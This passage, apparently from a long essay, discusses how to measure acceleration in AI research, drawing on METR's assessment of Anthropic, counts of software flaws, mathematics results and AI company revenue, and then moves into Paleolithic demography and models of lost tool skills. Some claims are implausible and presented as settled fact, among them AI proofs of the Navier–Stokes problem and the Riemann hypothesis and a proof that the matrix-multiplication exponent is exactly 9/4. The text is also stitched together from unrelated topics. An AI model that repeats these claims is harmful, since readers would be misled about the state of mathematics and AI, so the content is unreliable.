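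The link between loss and particular abilities is even harder to predict. Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until loss falls below a threshold, so loss can fall smoothly while performance on particular tasks improves abruptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

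Loss could also become less reliable if companies use it to set limits on their models. Pachocki wants to base shared safety standards on it, and Kaplan describes the proposal as a series of common limits that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Lorica notes that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Companies could also raise the measured loss on purpose. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, however capable it was.

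### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's evaluators had access to a much wider range of records at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's longer list, which adds measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

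METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit and reports that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

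The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these results for growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier period:

| Data or method | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

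Different ways of analyzing the data give a range of estimates wider than the statistical interval, and the lowest estimates show hardly any acceleration. The interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, so quoting it alone makes the result look more certain than it is.

Mowshowitz says that, on the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with its Mythos models, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when unreleased internal models are included, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration still does. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit well.

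Adding internal models can introduce a new error if they are dated differently from public ones. Suppose a graph places public models at their release and internal models when staff first used them, three months before release. The last year of the graph would then contain 15 months of progress, and a steady trend would seem to have sped up by a quarter. This error would be too small to explain a doubling, but large enough to affect the choice between a slope of 1.6 and one of 1.9.

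The lower figure for all developers has at least three possible explanations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two of them, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous critic, proposes that each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic may have done so later. The industry's speed-up in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no break that year but show one of about the same size in late 2025.

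This resembles the argument over the European Upper Paleolithic, where a sharp break marked when new people arrived rather than when their habits began. A break in one company's record may likewise mark when it adopted a method that a competitor already had. The 1.4 figure fits this account well, because the data for all developers in the earlier period already include OpenAI's faster progress.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, the simplest reading of 80 percent is that it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Figures on how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning each quarter would help to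 test this. METR saw data of that kind, but says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who could see it.

### Merged code and research output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic says this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality, but still takes it as a sign of acceleration.

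Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that the figure still implies a large increase in research output. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models of how people combine different kinds of work. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled the research each person completed. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

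One common model shows how much depends on those assumptions. If coding used to take a share *a* of a researcher's time, and other work can partly make up for a shortage of code, research output is multiplied by the growth factor in code raised to the power *a*. The second column uses the eightfold figure unadjusted. The third uses fourfold growth in useful code, assuming that AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same function.

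| Share of time once spent on coding | Growth in research if useful code grew 8 times | Growth if it grew 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 33% | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |

A reader of Kwa's note argued that if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, someone who used to spend half the day coding could at most double the other work, and so would need at most twice as much code, even if AI made coding take almost no time. Eight times as much code therefore suggests either that researchers found new uses for code once it became easy to produce or that they are producing code they don't need.

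More research per person would not speed up model improvement by the same amount either, because researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and some experiments fail whoever writes the code. An increase in merged code could therefore mean a smaller increase in research per person, and a still smaller one in the pace of progress.

### Staff surveys and experiments

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In a survey about Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three, according to the LessWrong user wunan. A few very high answers can cause a gap like that. If five people answer 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2 and 8, the median is 2 and the mean is 3. Heavy users are also likely to be the people AI helps most.

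Anthropic put the productivity gain from Mythos at four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. Survey respondents may have had something narrower in mind, such as the time they save on tasks they hand to the model, possibly including tasks they would not otherwise have done.

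In May 2026 METR criticized Anthropic's use of such a survey in a report on the risks of automated research. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In an experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

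When Becker, Rush and colleagues tried to repeat that experiment, more and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Those who rely on AI most were probably the most likely to decline, so the results would understate its benefit. The researchers had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

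METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigns each participant an AI model. In a pilot, participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence than a survey because participants don't have to guess what they would have done with another model. But the experiment covers only one task with an easily measured result, and research also includes deciding which problems to work on.

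### Interested parties and missing data

The companies that produce these figures have conflicting incentives about how to present them. Fast progress impresses investors, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures on code were self-reported, unaudited, and published days after the company had filed to go public. But evidence of fast progress can also bring a company closer to its own safety thresholds and to regulation.

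Anthropic's public wording in August 2026 shows how much a rounding choice can matter. The company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

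Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it used free access to the company's models and depended on it for data. For an earlier evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and let the company review and edit the summary before signing off on it. In the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't tell which way it would move their estimates.

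The timing of a disclosure can mislead even when every number is correct. OpenAI published its loss record after nine months of rapid improvement, not during the years when its loss hardly moved. If companies publish internal records mainly when they show something striking, the public will see more breaks in trend than a random sample of those records would contain.

Anthropic defended its redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI faces the same risk. A company could reveal less by publishing its loss as a percentage of an earlier model's, which would show the trend but not the level. Mowshowitz argues that the trend within one family of models matters most at first, so companies need not make their figures comparable right away. An auditor could hold the test text, include material other than code, and measure loss per character to remove the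 effect of a new tokenizer.

To show whether research had really sped up or spending had just grown, companies would also have to disclose each model's training compute, or at least its growth since the previous model, and the shares used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. They would need to date each model by the end of its training and include abandoned models, since OpenAI's failed attempts to scale up are central to the dispute over its curve. A fixed schedule would stop companies from choosing when to publish. If OpenAI had released its models' losses every quarter since 2023, outsiders would have known about the plateau before the break and could have predicted how fast a recovery would be.

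## Discovery counts and usage traces

AI companies choose which internal records to publish, but they have less control over the traces their models leave in the outside world. Programmers report software flaws, mathematicians post papers and customers pay bills. These records come from real work instead of tests, which makes them attractive evidence of ability. They are also hard to interpret, because each count depends on at least three things:

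count ≈ ability × effort × chance of being recorded

Ability here means the number of discoveries that a given amount of effort produces. If researchers report 100 flaws one year and 800 the next, their tools may have become eight times as productive, or the tools may be no better and people may have put eight times as much effort into the search. Ability, effort and the chance that researchers report a flaw they find may also each have doubled. Similarly, a region can yield more beads because archaeologists dug more of it. To isolate ability, an analyst needs figures for effort, such as how much computing went into the search, and for the chance of reporting.

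### Reported software flaws

The broadest set of such counts comes from Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, who published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* in August 2026. They plotted every public series of discoveries they could find in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. Reports of software flaws had risen sharply, and mathematical results had risen somewhat. Optimization, which means making programs and algorithms more efficient, showed no clear change. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

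The table shows four of the security series. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library. The fourth column assumes that reports continue at the same pace for the rest of the year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 46% |
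| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The last column is a weak guide to how much of the rise AI caused. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 14 are credited only to a person who works for an AI security company and who may have found the flaw by hand. Microsoft's figure could be too low, because people who use AI do not have to mention it. Flaws without any AI credit also became more common. cURL had 21 of them in less than six months, compared with nine flaws in total in 2025. Some of the finders may have used AI without saying so, and others may have searched harder without AI because they feared that attackers with AI would find the flaws first.

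A surge can also end while ability stays high, because old code contains a limited number of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, its developers add ten a year, and a new tool finds half of whatever is there each year. It will find 55 in the first year, about 33 in the second, and eventually only ten a year, even though the tool is as good as it was at the start. A falling count in 2027 would therefore not show that AI had become worse at finding flaws, and part of the 2026 count may come from a backlog of old flaws.

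### Severity and exploitation

The totals would exaggerate what AI had achieved if it mostly found trivial flaws, so one check is to count only the serious ones. METR found that the more severe categories generally grew more slowly, but still grew. cURL was an exception, as its flaws above the lowest severity rose from two in 2025 to 14 by late June 2026, faster than its low-severity flaws did, although the numbers are small. The flaws credited to AI were less serious on average, with 12 of 15 rated low compared with 10 of the other 21.

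A larger count in *The Epoch Brief*, by the Epoch AI researcher Luke Emberson, includes only high- and critical-severity flaws, so the surge is unlikely to consist only of trivial bugs. In June 2026, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 of these flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The count doesn't show how much of the rise came from the model's ability and how much from more effort spent searching, because Anthropic had given partners early access to the model through Project Glasswing to search their own code. METR notes that the company also offered up to $100 million in model usage for finding and fixing flaws.

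Counts of exploited flaws are a stricter measure because they include only flaws that attackers have used. In the first half of 2026, known exploited flaws rose by 10 percent from the previous six months, while all reported flaws rose by 45 percent, according to figures METR cites from the security company VulnCheck. The ratio of exploited to reported flaws therefore fell by about a quarter. The US government's list of exploited flaws also grew much more slowly than the general catalogs.

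The gap could mean that the additional flaws matter less, but VulnCheck cautions that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure. If attackers always waited a year, the number of flaws exploited in 2026 would depend on those reported in 2025, and it would stay flat even if the new flaws were just as dangerous. Defenders may also be fixing serious flaws before anyone can use them, in which case a low exploitation count would be a sign of AI's success.

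A fairer comparison would track each flaw for the same length of time after disclosure. Analysts could take all the flaws reported in the first quarter of 2025, find the share that attackers had exploited within six months, and do the same for the first quarter of 2026. This would remove most of the distortion from the delay. A low share could still mean either harmless flaws or quick repairs, so analysts would also need to record how soon users installed the fixes.

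### Mathematics papers and solved problems

Mathematicians post most of their new papers on arXiv, a public website. METR found that submissions in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Other fields of mathematics grew by very different amounts. METR treats these counts as a starting point, not a measure of discoveries, because a paper may contain a major theorem or a minor variation on an old one.

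In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked for signs of quality in about 70,000 papers from several sciences. The number of theorems and similar results per paper stayed flat up to 2025. Brand then had AI models check 4,800 proofs. This check was informative even if the models were imperfect reviewers, because errors that AI can catch should have become rarer if authors had begun to check their work with AI before posting it. Instead, these errors were if anything more common in 2025 than before, and some were simple algebra mistakes.

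Brand's data show how the choice of count can produce a trend. After 2022, researchers who had posted papers before 2020 put their names on many more papers per year, but their output was roughly flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Suppose three mathematicians each write two papers a year alone. If they start signing all six together, each one's count triples, but the total is still six. The data end before the surge in combinatorics, so they cannot show whether the papers of 2026 are better or worse.

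Lists of famous unsolved problems come closer to measuring value, because mathematicians agreed that the problems mattered before anyone solved them. METR checked several, including Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, 13 of which were solved from 2019 to 2025, a little under two a year. In roughly eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, mathematicians and AI models settled two more problems and half of a third. Even if the half counts as a whole, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions in that time at the old rate. This is weak evidence of a speed-up, as METR says.

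Paul Erdős left many more problems, but their solutions are hard to date. METR dated each one by the publication year of the paper cited for it on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, although Bloom warns against using the site to measure how quickly people solve problems. By these dates, the pace of solutions increased in 2024 and again in 2026. Many of the 2026 solutions are credited at least partly to AI, but METR has no good explanation for the 2024 increase.

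### Optimization and METR's four explanations

The optimization series are in some ways the best of METR's data, because several of them hold the test fixed. For example, testers play every new version of Stockfish, a chess program, 20,000 times against the same older opponent on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on Elo, the rating scale for chess players, with no sign of acceleration. Only one change is credited to a language model, and it made Stockfish 0.6 percent faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, gained between 0.6 and 13.1 percent a year from 2022 to 2025.

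AI set a record in a contest to train a small image-recognition system as fast as possible, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent. This improvement was not unusually large for the contest.

METR offers four possible reasons why AI seems to have sped up some fields more than others. They correspond closely to the three factors in a count: effort (spending), ability (difficulty for AI), and what enters the record (disclosure and data quality).

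Spending could explain much of the rise in discovered software flaws, given how much money companies put into the search after April. An analyst could test this by comparing discoveries per dollar. Such data are rare, but OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives some for a large set of results that the company released on October 6, 2026. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model solved roughly 9 percent of them.

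Without the number of attempts, 372 successes could mean a 90 percent success rate on 413 problems or a 1 percent rate on 37,200. The failures are also useful for future measurement, because OpenAI could give its next model the problems this one failed to solve, with the same computing budget, and see how many it solves. Outsiders have less information about an earlier set of results. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company also tried other major problems without success, but gives no count.

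Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the flat optimization series. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a simple model to improve the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR expected methods like this to speed up the whole field and calls their absence from the public record "somewhat of a puzzle".

Secrecy might explain part of the puzzle, since a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to disclose it. Google DeepMind has said that its AI system AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training time by 1 percent, and OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with improvements that made text generation over 15 percent more efficient. Neither gain appears in METR's seven public series. Outsiders may also find it harder to make such discoveries, because Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language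 models.

Companies often disclose results in batches. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covered ten results in August, and the October release covered hundreds. A chart by publication date would show a spike on October 6, even if the model had found the proofs at a steady pace over several weeks. Microsoft likewise dates flaws in its software by when it fixes and discloses them, usually in monthly batches.

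Imprecise dates can hide an acceleration. If mathematicians solve 40 problems in one year, but errors spread the recorded dates evenly over four, the chart will show ten a year. Infrequent measurements can also hide one. Gurobi had not issued its 2026 release when METR wrote, so its series ended in 2025 and could not show any effect of that year's models.

### The matrix-multiplication exponent

One of METR's seven optimization series, on matrix multiplication, changed completely within two months. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications for tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. Mathematicians have long wanted to know the lowest possible exponent, which they call ω. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by 2 raised to the exponent, which is eight for an exponent of 3 and about 4.8 for an exponent of 2.25.

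The table gives some of the records. Most come from the list in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026), and OpenAI's results come from *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

| Date | Lowest exponent anyone had proved possible | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | Strassen |
| 1981 | 2.522 | Schönhage |
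| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | Stothers |
| 2025 | 2.3713 | Alman and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | Google DeepMind and academic researchers |
| Late September 2026 | below 2.258 | OpenAI |
| Early October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

On August 14, METR reported that every record was a human proof and that the series showed no acceleration. That was a fair description. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) quoted the computer scientist François Le Gall, who called the improvements since 1987 "small" and "extremely difficult to obtain".

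AI contributed to a record that same month, but the gain was tiny. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the exponent by 0.00016. About 60 percent of that came from a better optimization method that the researchers designed, and the rest from AlphaEvolve's changes to it. METR's chart would still have looked flat with this point added.

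Then OpenAI lowered the exponent by 0.12. Several mathematicians soon proved the result in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) works out the method explicitly. Zadeh's paper, which improved the old record by about 0.00002, is dated October 6, the day of OpenAI's big release. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected it to be 2.

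The size of this jump by AI Impacts' measure depends heavily on the choice of earlier trend. A drop of 0.12 would have taken more than 700 years at the average rate since 2010, but about 16 years at the average rate since 1969, which includes the large gains of the early decades. Either figure counts as a jump under this measure, but only the first counts as a large one.

There was no warning in the chart, partly because it had so few points. Since 2010, a new record had appeared about every two and a half years. At that rate, there was a 78 percent chance of no new record between January 1 and August 14, 2026. If the rate had doubled in January, the chance would still have been 61 percent, and even a fivefold increase would have left it at 29 percent. The lack of a new record by mid-August was therefore almost no evidence that AI had failed to speed up the search. By contrast, Microsoft's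 flaws drew about 100 reports a month in 2025, so a doubling would stand out from random variation within a month or two.

The old records were also poor evidence of what a new method could achieve. Dupont and colleagues point out that every improvement in the past 40 years used the same technique, the laser method. The flat line showed that researchers were getting less and less out of it. OpenAI's model took a different approach, based on how polynomials multiply.

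A problem like this one is also close to an all-or-nothing test, so a 0.12 jump in the exponent does not mean that the underlying ability jumped as abruptly. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, observes that AI is now answering old questions outright instead of giving a slow series of clues.

Still, a lucky success on one problem would not explain the results well. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training the model on August 28, two weeks after METR's study. By September 21, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Before that, mathematicians had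 solved one of the seven in 26 years, and METR had set the list aside as too sparse to show a trend. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the list, followed in November.

The matrix-multiplication series is now useless for tracking progress, for a new reason. The exponent cannot go below 9/4, so the line will stay flat however capable AI becomes. The series has saturated like an old benchmark and does not belong in a 2027 average with other series.

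### Revenue and the mix of companies

Revenue is a trace of what people will pay for rather than what AI discovers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calls it a favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies are unlikely to keep paying large bills for something useless. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

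The totals that seem to show a clear acceleration combine companies that were growing at different speeds. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's tenfold. In the following example, a large company starts with $100 million in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while a small one starts with $10 million and grows tenfold.

| Year | Large company ($ million) | Small company ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Growth in total |
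|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | |
| 1 | 350 | 100 | 450 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 1,225 | 1,000 | 2,225 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 4,288 | 10,000 | 14,288 | 6.4-fold |
| 4 | 15,006 | 100,000 | 115,006 | 8.0-fold |

The growth rate of the total nearly doubles, although neither company ever grows faster than before. Total growth is an average of the two companies' rates, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year:

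total growth = (large company's share × 3.5) + (small company's share × 10)

The small company's share rises from 9 percent at the start to 70 percent by the end of year 3, which pulls the average toward ten. In European caves, the arrival of a new population likewise changed the archaeological record abruptly, though neither population needed to change its habits.

The total does grow faster, but that doesn't mean AI is improving faster. A simple correction is to keep the weights fixed. With the shares from year 0, growth in the example is 4.1-fold every year.

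A changing mix of companies does not fully explain Todd's figures for early 2026. If OpenAI had been growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, Anthropic would have needed about 70 percent of their combined revenue for the total to grow eightfold a year, but Todd describes Anthropic's majority as still to come. Anthropic's growth also sped up. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, an annual rate of 81-fold.

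Even that acceleration may be weak evidence of greater ability. Anthropic could have won customers from OpenAI, raised its prices or found a better way to sell a model it already had. Todd doubted that the company could keep up the pace, because it did not have enough computing power to serve so many customers. Such a shortage could also hide a real improvement in ability. A company with no spare chips cannot take on many more users even if its model gets much better, so its revenue may grow only as fast as it can build data centers.

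The price of computing power provides a partial check. It had been falling by around 30 percent a year, but rose by 30 percent in the four months before Todd wrote. This suggests that total demand for chips was growing faster than supply, which would not happen if customers were only moving from one AI company to another. But the price would also rise if chip production fell behind or if companies bought computing power in anticipation of better models. The increase alone therefore cannot show that AI had become more capable.

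## Capacity and expression: when ability comes before the behavior that shows it

Circumstances can keep capable people from making anything an archaeologist would notice, just as a shortage of chips can keep a better AI model from earning more money. Archaeologists therefore distinguish capacity, what people could do, from expression, what they did in the conditions they lived in. A sudden change in the record may reflect a change in either. Tattersall's theory, described earlier, depends on this distinction because it holds that people had the capacity for symbolic thought long before they used it.

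In *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity*, Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) argue that capacity and expression became less closely linked over human evolution. When people can make only what each could work out alone, better tools are evidence of better minds. Once each generation builds on what the last one taught, people can do things that no individual could have invented, and their skills depend heavily on whom they learn from. For example, most adults today can read because someone taught them, not because their brains differ from those of ancestors who couldn't.

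### How a small population can lose skills

A population can even lose skills while its members stay just as intelligent. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, shows how with a simple model. Suppose *N* people learn to make fishing nets by copying the best netmaker they know. Most of them end up worse than that person, by a typical amount *α*. Their results also vary, with a spread *β*, so a few learners do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of these. Average skill then changes in each generation by:

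change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with the number of learners, because the best of 4,000 people will usually be further above average than the best of 1,000. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich used for learners' results. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

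The table shows the change per generation for two skills, with *β* set to 1.

| | 4,000 learners | 1,000 learners | Learners needed to avoid decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier skill (*α* = 7) | +1.87 | +0.48 | about 620 |
| Harder skill (*α* = 8) | +0.87 | −0.52 | about 1,670 |

When the population falls, the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly, while the harder one starts to decline. The decline is gradual even if the population falls abruptly.

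Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, excavators found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for an easier skill. Henrich estimates that only about 800 of some 4,000 Tasmanians would have been learning any one skill, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practice it.

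### Population density in Africa and Europe

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended the model to many groups, simulating 100 of them over 100 generations. Each learner first copied a parent and could then improve by copying someone more skilled. People also moved between groups. Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference. Skills accumulated faster when groups lived closer together or people traveled further, because contact with skilled outsiders has the same effect as a larger group. In one simulation, a densely populated region stayed more skilled than its neighbor, which had a tenth of the density, even though people could cross between them.

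To compare the model with the archaeological record, Powell and colleagues took Europe 45,000 years ago as the standard. A study of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, had estimated Europe's effective population at that time at 2,905. Effective population is a genetic measure, usually much smaller than the number of people alive. Spread over 8.9 million square kilometers, that estimate comes to about one person per 3,000 square kilometers. They then worked out when other regions had reached the same density.

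| Region | Reached Europe's density (years ago) | First modern behavior, as they dated it (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | 90,000–70,000, possibly 160,000 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | about the same time |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | 22,000 for the full set of behaviors |

The African result is striking because it explains why modern behavior appeared so much earlier there than in Europe, with no need for a difference between African and European minds. But the two Asian dates are about 20,000 years too early, which Powell and colleagues attribute to flaws in the genetic estimates or to groups that rarely met. The match for the Middle East and North Africa now looks poor too, since the pierced shells from Qafzeh and the beads from Bizmoune Cave are far more than 40,000 years old. The critical density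 used as the standard is also very uncertain, because Europe's effective population could have been anywhere from 280 to about 16,000. The density could therefore be a tenth of Powell and colleagues' figure or more than five times as high.

### The case against population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both models. Their main theoretical objection is that the models' results depend on how people learn. If everyone copies a parent, or everyone copies the most common technique, a larger population does not become more skilled. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents.

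In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out that the 2004 paper had already allowed for this. If people copy the best performer only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the population needed to avoid decline stays the same. The link between population size and skill disappears only if nobody ever copies a more skilled person, which is hard to believe of any society. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. I think this reply answers the objection.

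The objections based on evidence are more damaging. Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People could make them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Yet Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and shell necklaces, which are all harder to make, so a loss of difficult skills does not explain why the bone points disappeared. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper.

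Newer genetic estimates also undermine the comparison between Africa and Europe. They suggest that African populations were shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when many of the new behaviors appeared, and that Europe's population was at a historic low when the Upper Paleolithic began.

Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology. Henrich and colleagues reply that several of these studies measured the wrong population. A small band that regularly meets its neighbors may learn from hundreds of others, so a census of the band is a poor measure of *N*. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count the people a toolmaker met 80,000 years ago.

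Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty, but their results conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) discuss an experiment in which larger groups did no better, but they think larger groups might benefit under other conditions. The models show that a population can lose skills without losing any mental ability. There is much less evidence that this produced the changes in the archaeological record.

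### Still Bay and Howiesons Poort

Two toolmaking traditions from southern Africa are a good test because each appeared, spread and vanished. Still Bay toolmakers shaped thin, leaf-like stone points on both faces, and the engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos Cave belong to the same tradition. Howiesons Poort toolmakers made small blades with one blunted edge and set them in handles. Afterwards, many of these features disappeared from the region for thousands of years.

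In 2008, Zenobia Jacobs and colleagues dated both traditions at sites across southern Africa. They put Still Bay at about 72,000 to 71,000 years ago and Howiesons Poort at about 65,000 to 60,000, a gap of more than 6,000 years. In 2013, Chantal Tribolo and colleagues got very different results at Diepkloof, a rock shelter in South Africa: Still Bay dated to about 109,000 years ago, and Howiesons Poort lasted from about then until 52,000 years ago.

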